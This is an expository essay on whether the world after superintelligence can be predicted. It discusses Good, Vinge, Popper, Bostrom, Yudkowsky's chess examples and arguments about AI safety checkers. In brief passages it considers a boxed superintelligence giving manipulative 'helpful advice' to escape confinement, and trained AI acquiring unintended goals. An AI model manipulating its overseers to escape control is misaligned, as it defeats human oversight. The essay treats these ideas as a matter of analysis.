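# Can we foresee a world with superintelligent machines, and can we plan for AI risk if we cannot?

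## Superintelligence, the singularity and the kinds of prediction at issue

A superintelligence is a machine, or system of machines, that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has released one. A chess program does not count, however strong, because it beats people at only one thing. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, and much of the argument is about whether anyone can know in advance. Some writers think nobody today can describe a world with superintelligence, while others think people can already work out a fair amount about it. Both groups are also divided over what to do in the meantime.

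The dispute is harder to follow than necessary because participants use both "the singularity" and "predict" in several senses.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote about what he called an ultraintelligent machine, and Good defined it as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. That is superintelligence with "all" in place of "nearly all". The argument then goes:

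1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines design better ones still, and so on, until human intelligence is "left far behind".

Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid growth in machine ability that results when machines improve machines. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many who quote that line leave off the condition, though Gizmodo's account of the paper includes it.

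Given the definition, it is hard to dispute that the machine would be a better designer than any human. But the definition does not establish Good's further claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine could design a better machine, but the improvement might be small, or the next one might take twice as long.

A simple growth model makes the crux visible. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation

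$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\phi}$$

where $X$ is the stock of knowledge (or, for present purposes, machine ability), $g$ is a positive constant, and $\phi$ measures how much the existing stock helps to produce more. If $\phi = 1$, growth is exponential and $X$ doubles at fixed intervals. If $\phi$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If $\phi$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and starting from $X_0$ the solution reaches infinity at a finite date, $t = X_0^{1-\phi}/(g(\phi-1))$. Nothing real becomes infinite, of course. Sandberg's view is that such a model can describe growth well for a while and then stop applying, because something outside the equation takes over. So the dispute about Good's last step is largely a dispute about $\phi$, and about how long it stays where it is.

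The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), thinks the growth assumptions are far too generous. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference with enormous amounts of labour and money. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit growth. If a share $p$ of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole gets faster by a factor of at most $1/(1-p)$. For example, if nine-tenths of the process can speed up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad also points out that fast growth tends to stop, as with world population, which a famous model from 1960 projected to reach infinity in 2026.

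These are good objections to a very long intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues against growth that continues until machines are several orders of magnitude beyond people, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Even if ability doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. He accepts that diminishing returns may matter much less for an advance that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. It is unclear what being a thousand times more intelligent than the best humans would mean, but a machine could far surpass them without reaching that level, so an explosion that ended early might still produce a superintelligence.

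### Three claims under one name

The word "singularity" entered the discussion before Good's paper. Sandberg quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its present use in a 1993 essay, which circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought existing models of the future would fail. In a 2005 talk for the Accelerating Change conference, he explained that he had taken the word from mathematics, where it can mark a place at which regular behaviour breaks down. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

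Other people have since used "the singularity" in different senses, and Sandberg lists nine. He finds three main groups among them and credits the division to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 1998, Bostrom observed that people who talk about "the singularity" combine three separate claims: that technology will at some point change extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards.

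Rapid technological change, superintelligence and an unpredictable future could each occur without the other two. Machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule might transform industry within a few years even if there were no superintelligence. Superintelligence might arrive after a century of gradual progress. The future can also be unpredictable without either. Someone in 1900 would have struggled to describe the year 2000. Fast change and superintelligence might also both come while the outcome remained fairly easy to predict. Bostrom thought this last combination was a real possibility, because superintelligent machines would be very good at making the world fit their values, so someone who knew those values could predict a lot about the future.

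This distinction matters when weighing evidence. Thorstad's objections, for instance, concern how fast machine intelligence would grow and how long that growth would last. Even if they are all correct, superintelligence could still arrive slowly and have consequences that nobody foresaw.

### Two strengths of unforeseeability

The claim that the world after superintelligence is unforeseeable can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that nobody can know anything useful about that world in advance. The weak claim is that it will be harder to understand in advance than the results of past inventions were.

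People easily slip between the strong claim and the weak one, though the two need very different support. A single useful piece of advance knowledge refutes the strong claim. The weak claim can be true however many predictions succeed, provided that people predict superintelligence less well than they predicted the railway. It also covers a wide range, from slightly harder to predict than the railway to much harder.

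The strong claim rules out only useful knowledge, meaning knowledge that could guide a choice. We can know that two and two will still make four in a world run by machines, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide anything. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if the strong claim were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell how actions today would affect the world after it.

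Vinge had sympathy for both versions. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen sent comments and Vinge responded to them. In his replies, Vinge called the mild version still very credible. His intuition favoured the strong version, though he admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

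### What one might try to foresee

"Is the world after superintelligence foreseeable?" is really several questions, and the answers need not match.

We can predict when something will happen without knowing what it will be like, as a commuter may know that the next train comes at 8.14 but not who will be on it. Predictions of the date of superintelligence are of this kind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine he described within the twentieth century, which is consistent with his expectation that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for the first third of the twenty-first century.

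Another kind of prediction concerns which actions an agent will take. A passenger in an unfamiliar city, for example, cannot predict which streets the cab driver will use. Good did not claim to be able to make this kind of prediction. He wrote that other machines would build the later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The results of the actions may be much easier to foresee. The passenger who cannot name the streets can still be fairly sure of reaching the station. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses a similar case to show that predictability does not always decrease as one looks further ahead. His traveller's location is unpredictable one hour into her journey, but after five hours she will be at her destination. The inference requires a competent driver and a passenger who knows where the driver means to go. A superintelligence is competent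 by definition, so the difficulty lies in knowing its goals.

Another kind of prediction concerns the broad shape of society. When the only large employer in a town closes, people can foresee lost jobs and cheaper houses without knowing which families will leave. Good (1962) attempted this kind of prediction for a world with very intelligent machines. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month, overpopulation because disease had gone, and unemployment because cheap robots were so efficient. A person could argue for or against these claims without knowing how the machines worked.

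The last kind of prediction is about what it would be like to live in a world with superintelligent machines. Expectant parents can learn from their friends how little they will sleep and how much they will spend, and still not know what having a child is like. The word "unimaginable" fits this kind of ignorance best. Life among superintelligent machines may well be unimaginable in this sense, but that does not settle how much people can foresee about dates, results and institutions.

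The strong claim has to hold for all five of these, at least wherever the knowledge would be useful to somebody, but the weak claim might easily be true of some and false of others.

### Forecasts that do not name one future

A prediction also does not have to pick out a single future. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree. On his account, there is some predictability if someone can rule out even one scenario, or has a basis for giving some possibilities higher probabilities than others or for criticising another person's probabilities as less reasonable. An insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn this year, but can run a business by knowing roughly how many will.

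The gain from ruling out possible futures can be measured. Someone who faces eight equally likely futures needs three yes-or-no answers to identify the right one, because $\log_2 8 = 3$. Ruling out four of them provides as much information as one of those answers, or a third of the total needed. In practice, it can be worth more. If an inexpensive precaution would have been useless only in those four futures, it is now worth taking whichever of the other four comes about.

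The forecasts that matter for decisions are conditional, of the form "if x is done, y will result", as Bostrom puts it. A government considering a rule for AI developers needs to know whether the rule would make bad outcomes less likely, not what the world will look like in 2050. That is sometimes easier to judge than the outcomes themselves, but sometimes harder, because the rule may have side effects that nobody has thought of.

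None of this shows that people have the knowledge in question, since anyone can write down a probability, and one with no basis is uninformative. But it does mean that defenders of the strong claim must hold that no one has, or could get, any basis for ruling out or ranking any of the futures that matter, which is a very demanding position.

### Why the question is no longer remote

For decades all this could pass for speculation about a distant time, until METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that November. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about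 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Even if the extrapolation is wrong, machines are now doing part of the work of improving machines, which Good expected only after the first ultraintelligent machine.

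### The positions

Vinge and those who follow him hold that the world after superintelligence is unforeseeable in the strong sense, or nearly so. Some AI theorists reply that we can often predict the outcome a more capable agent will bring about without predicting its moves. Others reply that economics and physics would still apply to superintelligent machines, and that scenarios based on them are useful.

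People who agree that much of the future can't be predicted disagree about what to do. Some want to prepare early, because waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late. Others see unpredictability as normal for new technology and a reason to go ahead. A third group argues that claims about AI risk are too vague to test or act on. Some philosophers worry that if nobody can estimate the total consequences of an act, there may be no basis for choosing one act over another, which would undermine all three positions.

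The record of past AI forecasts can settle part of this question. The rest depends on what sort of plan people can make without a detailed forecast.

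## The case that the world after superintelligence cannot be foreseen

The argument began as a problem about writing fiction. In the 1960s Vinge sent the magazine editor John W. Campbell a story about a person of superhuman intelligence. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Over the next thirty years Vinge developed that remark into a claim about the real future. Two arguments that arose separately support the same claim. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict knowledge before having it, and some writers on AI appeal to mathematical limits on predicting what a program will do.

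### The novelist's problem

Why would nobody be able to write the story? *Vinge law*, a wiki entry that reprints Vinge's account of the letter, gives an answer in the words of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. To portray a mind convincingly, an author has to supply its thoughts, such as the plan that gets the hero out of prison.
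2. An author who can supply a thought can think it.
3. So no author can supply thoughts that are beyond the author.

Yudkowsky lists three ways authors can cheat: planting useful objects in earlier chapters, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, and decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven adds that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks make a character faster or luckier than the author, but the author still has to find the solution.

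Novelists have mostly avoided the problem. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*, starts with *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally regard as the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Its boy genius dies before he can do much. In two later stories the genius dies or degenerates before carrying out a plan to conquer humankind, and in Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) most of the superhumans prefer to stay in hiding. Vinge similarly advised writers to keep the superhuman offstage or in disguise, or to show one who is still a child or already senile.

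The blogger James Wallace Harris thinks Campbell was being silly. In Classics of Science Fiction's *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025), he points out that Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA, and several about superhuman minds. Harris also cites *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a janitor into a genius who masters languages and does brilliant academic work. But the author, Daniel Keyes, could only report that his hero had made a great discovery, because to describe a real one he would have had to make it himself.

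A forecaster can often predict the effects of what a superintelligence achieves without knowing how it did it. If machines cure most cancers, pension funds will have to pay out for longer, whoever finds the cure and however it works, and an actuary needs only the new death rate to estimate how much. The novelist's problem of writing the thoughts of a smarter mind is much more serious for forecasters when the consequences depend on the content of those thoughts, as with a new weapon or an argument that changes people's minds. It is a very good reason to doubt detailed stories about what a superintelligence will do or what its life will be like. It is a much weaker reason to doubt predictions of outcomes, since people can often tell who will win a chess game without knowing the moves.

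### The opaque wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that the problem applies to real history as well as to stories. He reported that "hard" science fiction writers, who try to extrapolate from real technology, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now placed it within decades, because a civilisation able to settle the planets would probably build superhuman minds first. Vinge thought that once such minds existed, "our models must be discarded".

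Vinge reasoned that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation by letting some individuals die. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds, he argued, would bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. Animals understand very little of what people do, and he had written earlier that Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could.

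Vinge acknowledged how much his argument depends on this comparison. On what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to".

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Hal Finney, writing on the Extropians email list (1998), pointed out that even insects predict people in the ways that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, which often saves them. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived around people. Finney argued that people might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds while understanding almost nothing of their thoughts.

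This is enough to refute the strong claim if the analogy is its only support, since knowing what to run away from is useful. But it should not reassure anyone much, because insects got their instincts over a vast number of generations in which those with the wrong instincts died, and people would have had no such practice with superintelligence. Insects may also fail to predict the human behaviour that kills them. A cockroach that runs from footsteps may still eat poisoned bait.

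### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human." Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, and strong superhumanity is a mind of a different and greater kind.

Speed alone could give a machine a large advantage. At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, and two weeks allow about 38,000 years of thinking. Vinge used this example to argue against keeping a superintelligence locked up and asking it questions. He argued that a prisoner with that long to plan could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

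Vinge doubted that speed could make up for a lower quality of thought. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life, and implied that it would not. The example does not quite show that people are in the dog's position, because people write things down and build on them, so a thousand years of human life does produce new insight. But it does show that a sped-up human is not a good model for every possible superintelligence.

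Fast human-like minds would think thoughts that people could eventually reach. Predicting a society of them would be like predicting tens of thousands of years of human history. Nobody can do that in detail, but psychology and economics would at least be relevant. With strong superhumanity, the concepts those subjects use might no longer apply. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Employment forecasts count workers, and that count would mean little if workers could merge and split. Much the same is true of votes, contracts and criminal responsibility. Vinge thought that even the usual ideas of good and evil assumed separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

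This is a better argument than the one about animals because it shows one way existing models would fail. But it also undercuts the strong claim, because Vinge's explanation of why we cannot foresee the future partly describes that future. For example, anyone who knows that future voters may be able to copy themselves already knows that "one person, one vote" would need rethinking.

He also predicted in the essay that bans on the technology would fail, because any country or company that obeyed one would lose to those that did not. He thought human extinction was possible, and he expected that minds of merely human ability would still have uses. He wrote that people were still free to set the initial conditions, as someone who triggers an avalanche is, though it might not be clear which nudge was right. If people could know nothing useful about what would follow, they would have no reason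 to choose one nudge over another.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper was not writing about machines. His target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that scientific laws of history allow people to predict where society is going, and his main example was Marxism. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out the argument:

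1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational method can predict the future growth of human knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper found the second premise convincing in itself. He wrote that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history*). Someone who predicted next year's theorem along with its proof would have proved it this year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a more general version, in which no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper concluded that no society can do so either.

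Superintelligence would make the first premise more important. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, far more of the following decade would depend on things nobody knows now. This is a good argument for the weak claim, and it doesn't rely on comparing humans to dogs or insects.

A critic in Mises Wire objects that Popper's argument for the strong claim gets its result from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then of course nobody has it now. The critic compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference, because the critic would also bet that history will depend on things nobody yet knows,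 and with superintelligent machines that bet looks very safe.

The more serious problem is that people can know a lot about a discovery before making it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. A company that pays for vaccine research does not yet know the formula, but it knows what the vaccine has to do and roughly who will buy it. So even if premise 2 holds for the content of discoveries, it does not hold for everything about them, and the conclusion follows only for the details of history that depend on that content.

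Popper still thought people could know useful things about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place") from conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so he thought long-range prophecy about it was impossible. But he saw conditional predictions, which Bostrom thought mattered for decisions, as the ordinary work of science.

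He also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. This warning applies equally to extrapolating from recent AI progress to predict when superintelligence will arrive, and to assuming that people will stay in charge of new technology because they always have.

### From the wheel to self-improving machines

Nassim Nicholas Taleb illustrates the argument in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a Stone Age forecaster. A forecaster who leaves out the wheel will miss most of what matters. But one who can foresee the wheel knows what it looks like, and therefore "already know[s] how to build a wheel". The wheel suits the argument unusually well because the idea is most of the invention, whereas television took decades of engineering after people had the idea.

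The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi recently used similar reasoning to dismiss concern about superhuman AI. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her remarks from a video by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where both are researchers. She argued:

1. Forecasts that AI will become smarter than people by 2030 depend on machines soon being able to build machines smarter than people.
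2. Nobody can say exactly what operations the machines would have to carry out. Anyone who could would have built such a machine already.
3. So the forecasts are "purely speculative", and there is "no rational basis for concern".

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, replied in November 2026 that this argument would rule out too much. Nothing in it is specific to AI, so it would apply equally to concern about any technology that does not exist yet. It would also mean that economists could not forecast growth, since growth comes mainly from new and better technology. Häggström's other example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified, while Szilard and Albert Einstein had no rational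 basis for writing to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939.

Häggström succeeds against Hattiangadi's argument as she stated it, because we can have good reason to worry about something without having a recipe for it. His examples are weaker, though. Economists who forecast growth can rely on a long record of past growth, but nobody has a record of superintelligences. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium, so Einstein and Szilard knew the mechanism even though nobody could yet build the bomb. Hattiangadi could therefore retreat to the more careful principle that concern about a new technology needs either a track record or a known mechanism.

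But this principle would not lead her to the same conclusion, because AI developers have some of each. They train a neural network on data instead of writing down the operations it performs, then find out what it can do, and often cannot explain how it does it. Hattiangadi's second premise may well be true, but developers regularly build systems without the knowledge she says they would need. There is also now evidence about machines helping to improve machines. METR, for example, estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This evidence is more than pure speculation, though it does not establish that the process will continue to superintelligence.

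Häggström notes that her conclusion could mean that smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is very unlikely, or that people should ignore the possibility however likely it is. The first reading contradicts her own argument, because anyone who says that researchers will *not* find the missing steps by 2030 is also forecasting future knowledge. Rutherford's dismissal was a forecast of this sort, and a day later someone had the idea that would prove it wrong. The second reading amounts to dealing with new technology by trial and error. Häggström agrees that this has mostly served people well, since others can learn from a plane crash, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

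Hattiangadi's argument still has some force against confidence about dates. Somebody who doesn't know what steps remain should be very unsure how long they will take, and a forecaster who is very confident in 2030 deserves her criticism. Häggström would probably not object, since he likes Taleb's passage because it calls for humility.

### What mathematics proves about predicting programs

Some writers try to use a theorem to support the claim that superintelligence is unpredictable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program is safe for people.

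Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a competition on AI risk, explain how the proof works. Take any program $M$ and input $x$. Now build a second program, $A$, which runs $M$ on $x$ harmlessly and starts hurting people if $M$ ever stops. Then

$$A \text{ hurts people} \iff M \text{ stops on } x.$$

A safety checker that gave the right answer for every possible $A$ would therefore determine whether any given $M$ stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every $M$, so no such checker exists.

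The proof is sound, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. The same argument shows that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will behave like a calculator, yet as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, people still make reliable calculators. Engineers only need to build a program that they can check.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the result still matters to some extent. They argue that a very intelligent system could probably run any program, and that those who call a system safe must show that it is. The second point is reasonable, but the first is less worrying than it sounds, because an office computer can also run any program, and its owner may still know what it will do with the software installed on it.

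They also offer an argument of their own that they admit is less rigorous. They suggest that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it deliberates. But if a simple method could predict whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and know part of the result in advance. So no such method can exist.

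But people do know some results of their deliberations in advance. A host who has not decided between pasta and ratatouille can still be quite sure of not poisoning the guests. If knowing requires absolute certainty, the argument may hold, but then it rules out only a kind of certainty that engineers and governments almost never have about anything.

None of this transfers easily to forecasting a society. A solution to the halting problem must give the right answer for infinitely many programs, however long they run, whereas a forecaster considers one society over, say, thirty years and would accept a reasonably accurate probability. With a time limit, even the halting problem can be solved, by running the program for that many steps and seeing whether it has stopped. This helps a forecaster only if their computer is faster than the thing it simulates. Nobody could simulate a superintelligence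 in advance without more or less having one, which is the novelist's problem again. But most forecasting, like the insurer's estimate of how many houses will burn, doesn't rely on simulation.

The theorem also applies to ordinary laptops. Any limit it puts on prediction therefore already exists, so the theorem cannot explain why prediction would fail when superintelligence arrives.

### What Vinge defended in 1998

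By 1998 Vinge was defending much less than his essay had suggested. In the discussion that Hanson organised, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second claim is a version of the weak claim, but it adds that the difference would be one of kind. In *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list, Hanson (1998) replied that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

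Few people would deny Vinge's weaker claim that progress would become less understandable, but he did not say how much less, or how anyone could tell. Hanson soon complained that the concept had come to mean little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

Vinge's intuition still went against Hanson's view that creatures with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, but draw on far more powerful unconscious machinery. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge called "fairly imaginable". But in a 2008 interview with David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*,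 he said he was still more inclined than most people to think nobody could see past the singularity, and that a goldfish could not have understood their conversation.

He told the Extropians email list that he still liked to speculate, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. He ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. His first was a very sudden takeoff from many small computing systems working together. His second was no singularity at all, because software would become too complicated for anyone to manage.

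He also named signs for telling these two apart. If engineers went on designing every step of their software, he would bet on the failure. If they turned to less deterministic methods resembling biology, the singularity was more likely, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in terms borrowed from animals. This was a good guess, since neural networks, which developers train rather than write line by line, took over much of AI research in the 2010s. The forecast doesn't refute the strong claim, because it was about the approach to superintelligence and not the world after it. But it does show that someone who thought the world after superintelligence could not be foreseen could still foresee part of the path to it.

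He attached a 1996 scenario for the world after superintelligence, based on bacteria, which swap genes, and companies, which merge and split. In it, superhuman minds combine to work on a hard problem and separate when it is done, and the losers in a competition usually go on contributing what they know. He called it one "possible flavor of unknowability", and marked the phrase with a "sic" and a smile. He wrote that if the transition turned out to be gradual, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

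## The case that outcomes can be predicted even when actions cannot

Vinge held that no author can write the thoughts of a mind smarter than their own. Yudkowsky agrees, but rejects the conclusion that people can know nothing about what such a mind would do to the world. He argues that people can often predict the outcome of a more capable agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, and that they may even become more confident about the outcome as the agent becomes more capable. His favourite example is chess.

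### Vinge's Principle

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov and could not have predicted its next move. If they could have worked out its moves in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the AI wiki Arbital, generalizes this to say that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

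The rule fails in simple domains. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player, so extra intelligence doesn't help the opponent win. This holds only while the opponent is limited to moves on the board. An opponent with internet access might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player, and then the game would be as complicated as the rest of the world.

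Vinge's Principle concerns predictions that people can make unaided and in time to use them. One reader of the wiki objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by running its program with pencil and paper. This is true, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its work.

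*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) states a similar rule as a theorem and gives a proof by contradiction. If people could predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves, so they would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. The proof rules out predicting every decision, but a person could predict many of them without being nearly as intelligent. For example, a beginner can often predict that Deep Blue will recapture a queen. The paper also suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from the gap in intelligence between it and the person predicting. This is a poor guide, because incompetent systems can be surprising too. A program that searches among options people rarely consider may produce strategies that are unexpected but worse than a person's.

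### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will bring about. Yudkowsky explains it with a thought experiment. An amateur plays chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns she writes down a probability for every legal move. Her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that Deep Blue plays the moves she gives a 10% chance about one time in ten. Calibration takes little skill, since someone who knew only the rules could be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the same probabilities she would give for Deep Blue.

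In any position, the amateur has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Suppose that each turn her forecast puts 90% on sound moves and 10% on blunders. The chance that RandomBlue gets through 40 turns without a blunder is then

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5%, and it will more likely than not have blundered by its seventh turn. Even if she put 99% on sound moves, RandomBlue would have a one in three chance of blundering somewhere in the 40.

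She cannot tell blunders from brilliant moves, so her forecast includes blunders that Deep Blue would hardly ever make. Some of the moves to which she gives 2% throw away the queen for nothing, and others sacrifice it to force a win ten moves later. Deep Blue can find the winning sacrifices, while RandomBlue picks at random and often just loses its queen. She should therefore conclude that Deep Blue has found something she missed when it surprises her, but she can usually expect to win sooner when RandomBlue does.

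An onlooker can sometimes predict who will win a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the game consists only of moves. A safe is a simpler example. An onlooker who does not know the four-digit combination will give each digit a 10% chance at every step, whether the person at the dial is the owner or a burglar rolling a ten-sided die. But the owner will open the safe, and the burglar will succeed one time in 10,000. The onlooker can predict this without knowing the combination, because the owner's choices depend on it and the burglar's do not.

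Chess has no hidden facts of this kind. The amateur knows the rules and can see the whole board, and the value of every move follows from those. What she lacks is the computing power to work it out. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not be in her situation. If $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are the moves of a game, probability theory requires that

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_n) = P(m_1)\,P(m_2\mid m_1)\cdots P(m_n\mid m_1,\dots,m_{n-1}).$$

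Probabilities for the next move in every position therefore determine the probability of every complete game, and so of a win. Someone who could do all this multiplication and gave the same forecasts for both machines would have to expect the same results from both. The amateur cannot do it, since there are more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe. She is confident that Deep Blue will win because she knows its record and knows that it searches for winning moves. Strictly speaking, that belief conflicts with her move-by-move forecasts, but she is right to trust it over them when she bets on the result.

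The standard theory of rational choice has trouble describing someone who can predict an outcome but not the actions that lead to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the theory assumes reasoners who already know every logical consequence of what they know. For such a reasoner, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing what it will do. Researchers so far have only limited models of reasoners without this knowledge. This gap matters in practice because anyone who builds a machine more capable than themselves has to decide whether to trust it without checking each action. The paper compares the builder to a toddler supervising an adult helper.

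### When the goal is known

Even the results of simple systems can be predicted without predicting their actions. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The same is true of anything that corrects its course towards a known goal and is able to reach it. A more intelligent agent can get round a wider range of obstacles. For example, a mathematician may reasonably expect an AI system to prove a theorem without having any idea how the proof will go. AI systems have recently solved several famous mathematical problems.

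*The Future of Humanity* uses the same reasoning in its example of a traveller whose destination is easier to predict than her route. In that essay, Bostrom also proposed a forecast for whole civilisations, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He suggested that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, it will eventually produce every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, someone who can show that a capability is physically possible can predict that it will be developed, though not when or how. However, a catastrophe could end that effort, and having a capability does not determine how anyone will use it.

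Bostrom had made a bolder suggestion in 1998. He thought that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict a lot about the future, and he expected those values to come from the people who built it. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people will plausibly hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each value defines an end state that contains as much as possible of the thing valued, and the world would probably settle into one of those states. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on one of these tracks they would continue to its end. But he thought that someone who knew the universe would end up containing as much pleasure as possible might still be unable to work out what it would look like, or imagine the experiences in it.

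The list of tracks is short only if the builders get the values they intended. Bostrom mentioned a superintelligence that wanted to turn the universe into park benches, and found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. In 1998 it was natural to assume that programmers would write a machine's goals. Developers now train AI systems instead and cannot reliably tell what goals result, so they could produce an equally strange goal without intending to. There might then be so many possible tracks that knowing the world will follow one of them would be little help.

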